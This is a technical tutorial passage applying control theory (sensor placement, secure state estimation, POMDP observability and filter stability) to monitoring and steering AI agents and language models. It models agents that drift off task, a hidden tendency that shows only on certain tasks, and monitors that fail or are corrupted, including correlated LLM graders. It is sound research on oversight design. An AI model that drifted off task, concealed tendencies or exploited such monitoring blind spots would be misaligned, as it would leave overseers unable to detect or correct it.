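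Olshevsky proved that the set chosen this way is larger than the smallest possible set by at most a factor proportional to $\log n$. If $k$ variables are enough, together they cover all the eigenvectors still uncovered, so one of them must cover at least $1/k$ of those. Each step therefore leaves at most $1 - 1/k$ of them uncovered, and after about $k \ln n$ steps none remain. If five inputs could control a system of 1,000 variables, the bound is 35 inputs.

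His hardness result means no fast algorithm can have a much better guarantee than the greedy algorithm, but greedy usually does far better than its bound. On random networks of up to 100 nodes, it never needed more than two variables, and in over 99% of cases it needed only one.

### Diminishing returns

How well greedy does with a finer score than rank, such as a Gramian measure, depends mainly on whether the score has diminishing returns. The technical term is submodular. A score $f$ is submodular if, whenever $S_1$ is contained in $S_2$ and $a$ is outside both,

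$$f(S_1 \cup \{a\}) - f(S_1) \;\ge\; f(S_2 \cup \{a\}) - f(S_2)$$

In other words, a new location adds at least as much to a small set as to a larger set that contains it. If the score also never falls when a location is added, then greedy satisfies

$$f(S_{\text{greedy}}) - f(\emptyset) \;\ge\; \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{e}\right)\left[f(S^*) - f(\emptyset)\right]$$

where $S^*$ is the best set of $k$ locations and $1 - 1/e$ is about 0.63. To see why, suppose greedy has made some of its choices. Adding all $k$ locations of the best set would close the remaining gap, so with diminishing returns, at least one of them would close $1/k$ of it alone. After $k$ steps, at most $(1-1/k)^k$ of the original gap remains, and this is never more than $1/e$. No polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more for submodular scores in general, unless P = NP.

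For the controllability Gramian $W_c$, the position is as follows. The same holds for sensors and the observability Gramian.

| Score | Diminishing returns? | Guarantee for greedy |
|---|---|---|
| Trace of $W_c$ | Contributions simply add up | Finds the best set |
| Rank of $W_c$ | Yes | At least 63% of the best rank |
| Logarithm of the determinant | Yes, if the system is already controllable | At least 63% of the best improvement |
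| Minus the trace of $W_c^{-1}$ | Not always | No general 63% guarantee |
| Smallest eigenvalue | Not always | No general 63% guarantee |

The trace is the easiest score to optimise, but it can lead to a bad placement. If the operator of the four agents may put two sensors on the same agent, putting both on the reviewer gives the observability Gramian a trace of 6.84 over four steps. Putting one on the reviewer and one on a worker lowers the trace to 5.39, but only this second placement reveals the whole state.

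Guaranteeing 63% of the best improvement in the logarithm of the determinant can also be a much weaker guarantee for the determinant itself. If the best set would multiply the determinant by a million, greedy selection is guaranteed to multiply it by only about 6,200.

Adding a sensor or driver can raise the smallest eigenvalue more when others are already in place. For the four identical-worker agents, the smallest eigenvalue is zero with any single sensor, but about 0.28 with sensors on the reviewer and a worker. Greedy selection therefore can't rank the options for the first sensor, and if it picks the planner, no second sensor can raise the eigenvalue above zero. Summers and colleagues give an example with three state variables, in which an input adds 0.001 to the smallest eigenvalue when one other input is present and 0.033 when two are.

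They also claimed that the trace of the inverse, which is proportional to the average control energy, always has diminishing returns. Olshevsky (2016) found a counterexample in *On (Non)Supermodularity of Average Control Energy*. Adding a certain pair of inputs to two existing ones lowers the average energy by 0.003449, but by 0.003509 if a fifth input is already present. The faulty proof assumed that if one positive matrix is larger than another, its square is larger too, which is true of positive numbers but not always of matrices. The difference is less than 2%, but enough to invalidate the general guarantee. Summers and Kamgarpour (2017), in *Performance guarantees for greedy maximization of non-submodular controllability metrics*, later derived guarantees for some scores of this kind that depend on how far the score is from being submodular.

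Greedy selection often works well in practice, even when its guarantee is uninformative. When Summers and colleagues used it to place 7 inputs among 25 state variables, it reached about 99% of the best log-determinant score and beat 99.93% of all possible sets. The guarantee was uninformative there because every possible set scored above 63% of the best. Across 10,000 random systems, greedily optimising the smallest eigenvalue gave a slightly worse smallest eigenvalue, on average, than greedily optimising the trace of the inverse. An operator who cares most about the hardest direction may therefore do better by optimising a score other than the smallest eigenvalue.

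### Choosing sensors for a Kalman filter

The long-run error of a Kalman filter is a natural score for sensors, but greedy can do very badly with it. Consider three agents, each of which receives an independent disturbance of variance 1 at every step. Agent 1 keeps 0.99 of its deviation and the other two keep none. There are three error-free sensors to choose from, and the operator can afford two:

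$$y_1 = x_1 + 100x_2 + 100x_3, \qquad y_2 = x_1 + 100x_3, \qquad y_3 = x_2 + x_3$$

The best pair is the first and third sensors, because $y_1 - 100y_3$ is exactly $x_1$. But greedy selection starts with the second sensor, which is the best single sensor because it has the least interference from the other agents. It then adds the third, but this pair still gives only a very noisy reading of $x_1$. The variances of the errors in predicting the three agents' next deviations add up to about 39 for the greedy pair, compared with 3 for the best pair. The ratio of the two totals grows without limit as 0.99 moves toward 1 and 100 is replaced by ever larger numbers.

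The returns increase here too. The third sensor alone gives no information about agent 1, but together with the first it reveals agent 1's state exactly.

Ye, Woodford and colleagues (2020) proved in *On the Complexity and Approximability of Optimal Sensor Selection and Attack* that greedy selection can do arbitrarily badly even with only three state variables. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a long-run error within any constant factor of the best. This holds even if the system is stable and every sensor costs the same. By duality, it also applies to choosing drivers to minimise a long-run quadratic cost.

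These are worst cases. *Approximate Supermodularity of Kalman Filter Sensor Selection* (2019) derives bounds for greedy selection that improve when each reading reduces the estimation error less. In one setting, the measurement noise had more than ten times the variance of the process noise, and the state shrank to at most 0.3 of its size at each step. Greedy selection with 35% more sensors then had a guarantee similar to the usual one.

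### Estimating only what matters

An operator may want to know only one thing, such as whether the planner is off task. Let the rows of a matrix $F$ list the quantities of interest, so that the operator wants $z = Fx$. The system is functionally observable if the inputs and outputs determine $z$, which is the case if and only if

$$\mathrm{rank}\begin{bmatrix} M_o \\ F \end{bmatrix} = \mathrm{rank}\, M_o$$

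This means adding the rows of $F$ to the observability matrix $M_o$ does not raise its rank. With identical workers and a sensor on the reviewer, $M_o$ has rank 3. Adding the row $(1,0,0,0)$ for the planner leaves the rank at 3, so the reviewer's readings determine the planner's deviation. Adding $(0,1,0,0)$ for worker 2 raises the rank to 4, so the readings do not determine worker 2's deviation.

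In *Functional observability and target state estimation in large-scale networks*, Montanari, Duan and colleagues (2022) turned this condition into a method for large networks. They proved a version that depends only on the wiring and holds for almost all link strengths. It requires that every target have a path of influence to some sensor, and that no target belong to a minimal set of nodes that sends to too few receivers. The second requirement is met if every target has a self-term.

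Their placement algorithm then has two steps:

1. For each possible sensor location, a search along the links finds all the targets that have a path to it.
2. A greedy algorithm picks the location that covers the most targets, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and so on until it has covered them all.

Finding the smallest set of sensors is again NP-hard, but this score has diminishing returns, which limits how much larger the greedy algorithm's set can be than the smallest one. Networks with more links generally needed fewer sensors. As the targets grew to include every node, the number of sensors approached the number required for full observability.

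A second algorithm designs the observer, which usually has to estimate other quantities along with the target because the target affects the readings through them. For example, an observer that uses the reviewer's readings to estimate the planner's deviation also has to estimate the sum of the workers' deviations.

Montanari and colleagues illustrate the reduction in computation with a network of ten state variables, two sensors and one target. A standard observer has to estimate the eight variables that have no sensor, but theirs estimates only two quantities. If one sensor is removed, the target remains observable but their observer has to estimate seven quantities, so extra sensors can reduce computation even when observability does not require them. In a more densely connected version of the network with both sensors, it estimates five. They also applied the method to detecting false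 data in power grids and to estimating infection rates in places with little testing.

The wiring condition is not enough when agents are identical. Worker 2 meets it, with a path to the reviewer and its own memory term, but the rank condition shows that the operator cannot determine Worker 2's deviation. The operator therefore also has to check the rank, which requires knowing the link strengths.

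Controlling a few variables is also easier than estimating them, so the duality between control and observation does not extend to targets. To control a target, the inputs only have to affect it, but to estimate it, the operator has to separate its effect on the readings from the effects of other variables. For example, an operator at the planner can bring worker 2 to any value by accepting whatever happens to worker 3. An operator who reads the reviewer cannot find worker 2's value by ignoring worker 3, because the readings mix the two.

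### Distance and local information

The smallest set of sensors that makes a network observable may leave some state variables many links from the nearest sensor. Leitold, Vathy-Fogarassy and Abonyi (2018), in *Network Distance-Based Simulated Annealing and Fuzzy Clustering for Sensor Placement*, point out that this makes observation slow and vulnerable to failures. They keep the sensors needed for observability and add others to shorten the distances. Their search places the extra sensors at random, then moves them one at a time. It keeps every improvement and sometimes accepts a worse arrangement, but less often as the search goes on. Unlike a greedy search, it can undo an early mistake.

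Distance also matters when placing drivers. Ballotta and colleagues describe a study of brain networks with 90 regions, in which the energy needed to control a network from a single driver varied by orders of magnitude depending on the region chosen. It was lowest for hubs that could reach every other region within three links. Adding more hubs as drivers helped little, because hubs are mostly linked to each other. The smallest sets of drivers that put every region within one link of a driver included both hubs and less connected regions. These sets contained roughly 10% of the regions, but controlling the network with them took about as much energy as driving all 90.

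Even with well-placed drivers, the standard minimum-energy formula makes each driver's input depend on the state of nearly every node. The formula uses $W_c^{-1}$, which generally has few zeros even when $W_c$ has few nonzero entries. In *Global network control from local information*, Haber, Molnar and Motter (2025) found that most entries of the inverse are tiny in many networks. They replace the inverse with a matrix $X$ that has nonzero entries only in chosen places, with values that bring $W_cX$ as close as possible to the identity matrix. Each driver can then compute its inputs in one step from the current and desired states of nearby nodes, and the computation grows only in proportion to the size of the network.

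How large the neighbourhoods must be depends mainly on the condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of the Gramian's largest eigenvalue to its smallest. Suppose the nodes lie in a line and $W_c$ has nonzero entries only on its diagonal and for adjacent nodes. Haber and colleagues' bound on the entries of the inverse then shrinks with each node of distance by a factor of

$$\frac{\sqrt{\kappa}-1}{\sqrt{\kappa}+1}$$

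With $\kappa = 4$ this factor is 1/3, and the bound falls to about 0.002% of its starting value ten nodes away, whereas with $\kappa = 10{,}000$ it is still at 82% at that distance. Removing inputs tends to raise $\kappa$, so an operator who uses fewer drivers may have to collect information from farther away.

An operator may also have to act after a delay. Conger, Lin and colleagues, in *Characterizing Controllability and Observability for Systems with Locality, Communication, and Actuation Constraints*, measure control by the volume of states reachable with a fixed amount of energy. They give conditions under which limits on how far and how fast information travels do not reduce this volume. In their experiments, delays in acting gradually reduced it. If the same holds for groups of AI agents, a supervisor may lose more control by waiting for complete information than by acting on reports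 from nearby agents.

### Sensors that fail or report falsely

So far we have assumed that every sensor and driver works. Pequito, Ramos and colleagues (2014), in *The Robust Minimal Controllability Problem*, consider inputs that may fail. If all the eigenvalues are different and up to $s$ inputs may fail, at least $s+1$ inputs must cover each eigenvector. By duality, the same is true of sensors. To keep the system observable after losing any one sensor, the operator of the four agents needs two sensors on the reviewer and two among the workers, four in all.

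A sensor that reports false values is harder to deal with than one that stops reporting, because the operator doesn't know which readings to discard. Estimating the state despite such sensors is called secure state estimation. Suppose up to $s$ sensors are corrupted and may report anything, while the rest are free of noise. The operator can always determine the starting state if and only if the system stays observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed.

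To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that removing some set of $2s$ sensors makes the system unobservable. Two different starting states, $x$ and $x'$, then give the same readings on all the remaining sensors. Split the removed sensors into two groups of $s$, and suppose the first group gives the readings it would give from $x$, while the second gives the readings it would give from $x'$. The operator cannot tell whether the system started at $x$ with the second group corrupted or at $x'$ with the first group corrupted.

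The condition is also sufficient. The operator looks for a starting state that matches the readings of all but at most $s$ sensors, and the true starting state does. If a second state did too, both would match the readings of all but at most $2s$ sensors. Under the condition, the remaining sensors determine the state, so the two states must be the same.

To tolerate one corrupted sensor, the operator of the four agents therefore needs three sensors on the reviewer and three among the workers. With six sensors, the operator can find the false one by leaving out each in turn. If ten out of 100 sensors might be corrupted, there are about $1.7 \times 10^{13}$ sets of ten to try leaving out. It can also be hard to know which sensors to protect. Ye and colleagues showed that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably find a set of sensors whose removal does nearly the greatest damage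 to a Kalman filter.

The three sensors on the reviewer must also be able to fail separately. Suppose that three language models grade the reviewer's report as on task or off task, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong 2.8% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if they are copies of one model that always make the same mistakes. The copies also never disagree, so the operator gets no warning from them when they are wrong.

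One fault in the shared model corrupts all three sensors at once, so the copies count as a single sensor under the $2s$ rule. The operator would still need two more sensors on the reviewer that fail for different reasons. The copies don't help with observability either, because they only repeat a row of $C$. Sensors with different designs can also share a fault, for example if they all read the same altered log or one owner controls them all.

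## Random and nonlinear systems with hidden states

The rank tests assume that the system is linear and free of noise, and AI agents are neither. Hermann and Krener (1977), in *Nonlinear Controllability and Observability*, took up Kalman's questions for systems of the form

$$\dot{x} = f(x, u), \qquad y = h(x)$$

where $f$ and $h$ may be curved but must be smooth, so that we can differentiate them as often as we need.

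### Observability from derivatives of the output

Hold the input fixed for now. By the chain rule, the output changes at the rate $\dot{y} = \frac{\partial h}{\partial x} f(x)$, which is again a function of the state. Differentiating again gives $\ddot{y}$, and so on. The nonlinear observability matrix records how this list responds to small changes in the state:

$$\mathcal{O}(x) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x}\big(y,\; \dot{y},\; \ddot{y},\; \dots,\; y^{(n-1)}\big)$$

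If the matrix has rank $n$ at a state $x$, an observer can tell $x$ from every state close enough to $x$. In a linear system, the rows are $C, CA, CA^2$ and so on, so the condition reduces to Kalman's test.

In a nonlinear system, the observability matrix depends on $x$, so the test can pass in one region and fail in another. For the Rössler system measured through $z$, Aguirre and colleagues give the determinant as $-z^2$, so the test fails on the plane $z = 0$ and barely passes close to it.

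Passing the test also doesn't guarantee that an observer can distinguish states that are far apart. Suppose an agent's deviation decays according to $\dot{x} = -0.5x$ and a grader reports only its square, $y = x^2$. The test passes at $x = 1$, and the grader's readings distinguish a start at 1 from a start at 1.1. But starts at −1 and 1 give identical readings at all times, so the observer can never tell whether the work is too long or too short.

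Observability can now depend on the input as well. Take

$$\dot{x}_1 = u\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = 0, \qquad y = x_1$$

and think of $x_2$ as a fixed tendency that affects an agent's work only on certain tasks, those with $u \neq 0$. While $u = 0$, the output is constant and $x_2$ never shows. With $u = 1$, the slope of the output is exactly $x_2$. An operator who avoids the revealing tasks could watch for years and learn nothing about the tendency.

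Controllability weakens too. If $\dot{x} = u^2$, the operator can raise the state to any higher value but can never lower it. This system still passes the derivative test for inputs, because in general the test shows only that the reachable set contains a region of full dimension, a weaker property called accessibility.

One way around these difficulties is to linearise the system near an equilibrium or along a planned trajectory. Liu and Barabási illustrate the second option with a rocket that burns fuel at a constant rate. Its mass falls as it climbs, so the matrices $A$ and $B$ change with time. The linearised model describes only small departures from the planned flight.

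None of this fits text well, because a language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. No small change turns one token into another, so we cannot take derivatives of the text. The probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens do vary smoothly with the numbers inside it, but an outside observer usually sees only the token that was drawn. We therefore need a theory that starts from probabilities.

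### The belief update

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a hidden state $x$, inputs $u$ (usually called actions) and outputs $y$ (observations). At each step:

1. The operator chooses an action $u$.
2. The state moves from $x$ to $x'$ with probability $T(x' \mid x, u)$.
3. The operator sees an observation $y$, which has probability $O(y \mid x')$.

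A reward function scores what happens. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from the record so far, and the operator wants one with a high expected total reward over $H$ steps.

The operator's belief state $b$ gives the probability of each hidden state. Updating it takes two calculations, a prediction from the action and a correction from the observation:

$$\bar{b}(x') = \sum_x T(x' \mid x, u)\, b(x), \qquad b_{\text{new}}(x') = \frac{O(y \mid x')\,\bar{b}(x')}{\sum_z O(y \mid z)\,\bar{b}(z)}$$

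For example, suppose an agent is either on task or off task. An on-task agent goes off task with probability 0.1 at each step. An off-task agent stays off task unless the operator sends a reminder, which brings it back with probability 0.8. A monitor raises an alarm with probability 0.6 if the agent is off task and 0.4 if it is on task.

Suppose the operator starts at 50% and does nothing. The predicted probability that the agent is off task is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.55$. If an alarm follows, the corrected figure is

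$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.55}{0.6 \times 0.55 + 0.4 \times 0.45} \approx 0.65$$

If the operator had sent a reminder, the prediction would have been 0.15, and the same alarm would have raised it only to 0.21. The Kalman filter does the same two calculations for linear systems with normally distributed noise.

The belief contains everything in the record that helps predict the system's future, so the operator can treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observed system. This works only for an operator who has the whole record, and two operators with separate records hold different beliefs.

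### Distinguishing beliefs

Kalman's definition of observability requires different starting states to give different outputs. In the example, either state can produce any sequence of alarms, so no sequence identifies the starting state with certainty. *Observability and nonlinear filtering* (van Handel, 2007) instead calls a system observable if different starting distributions give different probabilities for the outputs.

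Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, use a version with a number attached. Let $Ob$ be the distribution of the next observation when the state has distribution $b$. A POMDP is $\gamma$-observable if, for every pair of beliefs and at every step,

$$\|Ob - Ob'\|_1 \;\ge\; \gamma\, \|b - b'\|_1$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute differences. A sensor that reports the true state half the time and a random state otherwise has $\gamma = 1/2$.

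For the alarm, certainty that the agent is off task and certainty that it is on task are beliefs a distance of 2 apart. They give observation probabilities of (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), which are 0.4 apart, so $\gamma = 0.4/2 = 0.2$.

We can translate this into a number of readings if the agent never changes state. The operator takes $n$ independent readings and decides that the agent is off task if more than half are alarms. The fraction of alarms has mean 0.6 or 0.4 and standard deviation $\sqrt{0.24/n}$. By the normal approximation, the error is 5% when the distance of 0.1 from the threshold equals 1.645 standard deviations:

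$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2 \times 0.24}{0.1^2} \approx 65$$

With alarm probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, $\gamma$ is 0.1 and the operator needs about 268 readings, so halving $\gamma$ roughly quadruples the number of readings needed. If the two probabilities are equal, $\gamma$ is zero and the readings never change the belief.

These figures hold only if the state does not change. If the agent switches between on task and off task with probability 0.1 at each step, older readings become less informative about its current state. An operator who starts at 50% and then sees only alarms will never be more than 83% sure that the agent is off task, even though $\gamma$ is still 0.2.

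The definition compares beliefs instead of single states because a mixture of states can give readings the same probabilities as another state does. Suppose each agent is permanently one of three kinds, with alarm probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of an alarm on a single reading differs between any two kinds, but it is 0.5 both for an agent known to be of the middle kind and for an agent equally likely to be of either outer kind. So $\gamma$ is zero for one reading. Two readings are enough to separate these beliefs, since the probability of two alarms is 0.25 in the first case and 0.34 in the second.

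McDonald and Yüksel (2018), in *Converse Results on Filter Stability Criteria and Stochastic Non-Linear Observability*, cover such cases with "$N$-step observability", which uses the joint probabilities of $N$ readings. For a system with $n$ hidden states and no inputs, they also give a rank test much like Kalman's. If $T$ holds the transition probabilities and $R$ the observation probabilities, with one row per state, the system is observable when

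$$[\,R \;\; TR \;\; \dots \;\; T^{n-1}R\,]$$

has rank $n$. Unlike Kalman's, this test can miss observable systems. The three kinds of agent fail it, with a rank of 2, because it looks at the probabilities of each reading separately and the evidence here lies in how often alarms come in pairs.

### What informative observations gain for planning

Planning means finding a good policy when all the probabilities are known. With two actions and two observations, there are $4^{50}$, or about $10^{30}$, possible records after 50 steps, and the best action may depend on the whole record. Golowich and colleagues note that even approximating the best achievable reward to within a constant is PSPACE-hard, or at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

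Their theorem is that $\gamma$-observability removes most of this difficulty. With $S$ states, $A$ actions and $Z$ observations, an algorithm finds a policy within $\epsilon$ of the best in time

$$H\,(ZA)^{\,c \log(SH/\epsilon)/\gamma^4}$$

for some constant $c$. For fixed $\gamma$ this is quasipolynomial, a rate of growth like $n^{\log n}$. When $n$ is 1,000, $n^{\log_2 n}$ is about $10^{30}$, while $2^n$ is about $10^{301}$. The algorithm works because old evidence soon stops mattering, so a policy that looks only at a short window of recent actions and observations does nearly as well as one that remembers everything.

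The theorem makes no assumption about how the state changes, so it suits an operator who can buy better sensors but cannot redesign the system. The theorem does require at least as many possible observations as hidden states. Its condition on beliefs is also essential. Golowich and colleagues prove that if observations distinguish single states but not beliefs, as with the three kinds of agent, planning can still take close to exponential time, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how hard certain logic problems are. Under the same conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm exists even for $\gamma$-observable systems.

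The guarantee describes how running time grows but is of little use for estimating the running time itself. For two states and $\gamma = 0.2$, the bound on how fast beliefs converge requires a window of about 1,900 steps to reduce the expected distance between beliefs to 0.1. This method is unnecessary for two states, because the belief is a single number and the operator can divide its range into small intervals.

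*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) replaces $\gamma$-observability with a weaker condition. A sensor is $\rho$-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from one observation is right with probability at least $\rho$, whatever the state is. Over roughly $\log(1/\delta)/\rho$ steps, at least one guess is right with probability $1 - \delta$. The planner cannot identify the correct guesses, so it keeps the recent record and a probability distribution over how long ago the last correct guess occurred. These are enough to reconstruct the belief approximately.

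Any $\gamma$-observable sensor is $\gamma^2/9$-decodable. The best $\rho$ for a given sensor is also quick to compute, whereas Dobson and colleagues prove that computing the best $\gamma$ is NP-hard in general. But $\rho$ does not measure how much a sensor reveals. The alarm with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 has $\rho = 0.6$, and a broken alarm whose output does not depend on the agent still has $\rho = 0.5$, because a coin toss identifies either state half the time. A high $\rho$ shows that planning is manageable, but this may be only because there are few states.

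Planning over an unlimited horizon remains hard even with strong sensors. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2026) defines a revealing POMDP as one in which each state has some chance of producing an observation that identifies it. Such a system is $\gamma$-observable, with $\gamma$ at least as large as the smallest of these chances. Yet *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs* (2026) proves that approximating the best long-run average reward in these systems is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

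### What they gain for learning

An operator who doesn't know the probabilities has to learn them by trial. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022; this is Qinghua Liu, not the Yang-Yu Liu of the driver counts) uses a combination lock to show why this can take impractically many attempts. The lock has a good and a bad state at each step. One action keeps it in the good state, and any other sends it to the bad state for the rest of the attempt. The observations are the same in both states until the end, when a reward shows whether every action was correct. With ten actions and eight steps, the operator may have to try 100 million sequences. Planning for the same lock would be trivial for an operator who already knew the code.

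Their weakly revealing condition rules out such locks. The matrix of observation probabilities has one singular value per hidden state, and the condition requires the smallest to be at least some $\alpha > 0$. This is close to $\gamma$-observability, but it measures distances with squares instead of absolute values. They prove that $\alpha/\sqrt{S} \le \gamma \le 4\sqrt{Z}\,\alpha$. For the alarm, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.2.

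Under this condition, the number of attempts needed for a near-optimal policy is polynomial in $1/\alpha$, $1/\epsilon$ and the size of the problem. The algorithm keeps every model that explains the data almost as well as the best one. It follows the policy of the remaining model that predicts the highest reward, adds the result to the data, and repeats. Each time, the operator either gets that reward or collects evidence against the model.

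The algorithm reduces the number of attempts needed but not the computation, because choosing the most promising model requires solving hard planning problems. It also needs many attempts from the same starting conditions, which are easier to arrange for a software agent in a test environment than for one that has already sent emails or changed a database.

When there are more hidden states than possible observations, one reading can't satisfy the condition, but $m$ consecutive readings may. The three kinds of agent satisfy it with $m = 2$. The number of attempts needed then grows as a power of $A^m$. Liu, Chung and colleagues show that some systems require at least on the order of $A^{m-1}$ attempts, so evidence that takes ten well-chosen steps to appear can be almost as hard to find as the lock's code.

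### Reaching a target with a stated probability

Controllability needs a new definition for a similar reason. When the system is random, no input can guarantee an exact state, and a continuous state will usually hit any exact value with probability zero. The operator can instead name a target set $G$, a deadline $\tau$ and a probability $p$, and ask whether some policy achieves

$$\Pr\big(x(t) \in G \text{ for some } t \le \tau\big) \;\ge\; p$$

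from the current belief. Finding the policy with the highest probability is a planning problem, and it is hard in general for the reasons already given. For a language model, even the probabilities for one fixed prompt have to come from repeated samples.

Reaching the target set and staying in it are separate requirements. Consider the agent that drifts off task with probability 0.1 and returns with probability 0.8 after a reminder. It starts off task, and the operator sends a reminder at every step.

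| Demand | Probability |
|---|---|
| On task at some point in the first three steps | 99.2% |
| On task at the third step | 88.8% |
| Once on task, stays there for the next 20 steps | 12.2% |

The first figure is high because the agent misses the target only if three reminders in a row fail. The last is $0.9^{20}$, and more reminders would not raise it, because they bring the agent back after it drifts but do not prevent drifting. In the long run the agent is on task 89% of the time, so these reminders are good enough if the operator needs it on task most of the time, but not if a single lapse can delete a customer's files.

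Partial observation also means that the operator cannot stop when the agent reaches the target, because the alarm never shows for certain that it has.

### Inputs chosen to gain information

An action can change both the state and what the operator learns. Dual control means choosing actions with both effects in mind.

Suppose the operator assigns a 50% probability to the agent being off task. Restarting the agent incurs a loss of 3, and leaving it running incurs a loss of 10 if it is off task. Leaving it alone therefore has an expected loss of 5, so restarting is better. One more reading from the monitor would have no value because it would not change this decision. Even with no alarm, the probability would fall only to 40%, and leaving the agent alone would still have an expected loss of 4, more than the 3 from restarting.

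Now suppose the operator can ask a test question that off-task agents fail with probability 0.9 and on-task agents fail with probability 0.1. If the agent fails, the operator restarts it at a cost of 3. If it passes, the probability that it is off task is 10%, and leaving it alone has an expected cost of 1. The two results are equally likely, so the average cost is 2, and the question is worth asking if it costs less than 1. A controller that acted on its best estimate and ignored the value of information would never ask it.

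Under the separation principle, the controller does not choose inputs for the information they provide, which is why the standard controller failed to learn the hidden state in Sattar's example of a sensor that needs an input to work. Liu and Chung's algorithm for several readings is designed to avoid this problem. It follows a promising policy for part of an attempt and then acts at random, which reveals more about the hidden state at that point but reduces the reward.

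Learning is much easier when the operator can request a reliable measurement at any time. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) proves that a problem with such a measurement satisfies the weakly revealing condition over two steps with $\alpha = 1$, so the number of attempts needed to learn is polynomial. Measuring may also do harm that appears later, for example if a test question stays in an AI agent's context.

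McDonald and Yüksel note that one-step observability does not depend on the policy, because it concerns only the sensor, while observability over several steps can depend on which actions the operator takes.

### Forgetting a wrong starting belief

The belief update needs a starting belief, and the operator's may be wrong. A filter, the rule that turns observations into beliefs, is stable if the beliefs computed from a wrong starting belief and from the right one converge as observations arrive. The wrong starting belief must not give probability zero to anything that is possible, because the update can't raise a probability of zero, whatever the evidence.

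Two operators watch the same monitor of an agent that is permanently off task. The monitor raises an alarm with probability 0.6 when the agent is off task and 0.4 when it is on task. One operator starts with a 10% belief that the agent is off task and the other with 90%. Each alarm multiplies the odds by 1.5, and each silence divides them by 1.5. After 65 readings with a typical 39 alarms, their beliefs are 95.6% and 99.9%.

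McDonald and Yüksel describe two separate mechanisms that can make a filter stable. The observations can be informative, as here, or the system's early states can gradually stop affecting its later ones. If the agent switches state with probability 0.1 at each step and the monitor is broken, the gap between the two operators' estimates still shrinks by a fifth at each step, from 0.8 to below 0.09 after ten steps. Both estimates end up near 50%, so the operators agree without having learned anything about the agent's state. Agreement between observers who started from different assumptions is therefore weak evidence that their sensors work.

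McDonald and Yüksel prove that observability makes the operators' predictions of the next state merge, and that under mild smoothness conditions their beliefs about the present state merge too. Van Handel's earlier result covers systems whose state stays within a bounded region. *Uniform observability of hidden Markov models and filter stability for unstable signals* (van Handel, 2008) shows that observability may not be enough when the state is unbounded, and gives a stronger condition that is. If there are finitely many states, the operator needs less than full observability. It is enough that any two starting distributions the outputs cannot distinguish eventually lead to the same distribution of states. This condition is similar to detectability in linear systems, which is also weaker than observability.

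Those theorems guarantee that beliefs eventually merge, while $\gamma$-observability gives a rate. Golowich and colleagues compare the true belief with one that starts with all states equally likely, and prove that the expected distance between them after $t$ steps is at most $(1-\gamma^4)^t S$. The bound holds on average, and a single observation can still move beliefs further apart. If one operator's belief is 1% and another's is 50% when an agent fails the test question, their beliefs rise to 8% and 90%.

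Control inputs complicate the proofs. *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) points out that results for systems without inputs do not carry over directly, because a policy can make the next input depend on past measurements in any way.

A filter can recover from a wrong starting belief, but it may not recover from a wrong model. Suppose the operators still use alarm probabilities of 0.6 for an off-task agent and 0.4 for an on-task one, but a change to the monitor has lowered the true values to 0.45 and 0.35. The two states remain distinguishable, with $\gamma = 0.1$. But an off-task agent now produces more silences than alarms, and the operators count each silence as evidence that it is on task. If they start with a 50% belief that such an agent is off task, a typical run of 65 readings lowers that belief to about 7%, and further readings push it toward zero.

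## A single language model as a system to steer and observe

The theory for random systems with hidden states assumes the state is already defined. For a language model, researchers must first define the state, and they have done so in different ways. The choice matters because a model can be observable under one definition and unobservable under another. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys work connecting control theory and language models and describes it as fragmented, with no unified framework.

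### What counts as the state

Most language models are transformers. A transformer reads the tokens in its context window, the stretch of text it can process at once, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the calculation runs again. Liu, Soatto and colleagues (2024), in *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models*, write this loop as a state-space model (this is Tian Yu Liu, neither of the two Lius mentioned earlier). For a window of $c$ tokens,

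$$x_i(t+1) = x_{i+1}(t) \;\; \text{for } i < c, \qquad x_c(t+1) = \pi\big(\phi(x(t))\big)$$

Here $\phi$ is the network and $\pi$ is the rule that picks a token. At each step, the oldest token drops out, the others move one place forward, and the new token takes the last place.

The network's weights do not change during use, so the tokens in the window, together with future inputs and the randomness in $\pi$, determine everything that follows. The window is therefore the state. The state doesn't have to include the activations, the numbers the network computes when turning text into probabilities, because the same text gives the same activations apart from rounding. Liu and colleagues call the activations the model's "mental state", but define them as an output in their equations, $y = \phi(x)$.

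This works only if the window holds everything that the system carries forward, and many systems carry more:

| System | State |
|---|---|
| Transformer that works only from visible text | The tokens in the window |
| Chatbot with a system prompt (the provider's instructions, placed before the conversation) | The tokens in the window, including some that the user cannot see |
| Agent with memory and tools | The window, the stored files and whatever the tools can change |
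| Model that takes some steps without producing a token | The window and the vector it passes from one step to the next |
| Mamba, which carries a vector forward and does not reread the text | The vector |

Mamba is the closest to Kalman's model. Its vector follows $h_k = \bar{A}h_{k-1} + \bar{B}x_k$, except that the matrices change with each token. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-Based Language Model* (Mabrok and Zafari, 2025) uses these matrices to score each token by how strongly it enters the vector, how long its effect lasts and how much that effect shows in later outputs. In three Mamba models, recent tokens scored much higher than early ones. The score measures influence, which is not enough to establish controllability, since the operator of the four agents influenced both workers but could not control them separately.

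### Steering the next token

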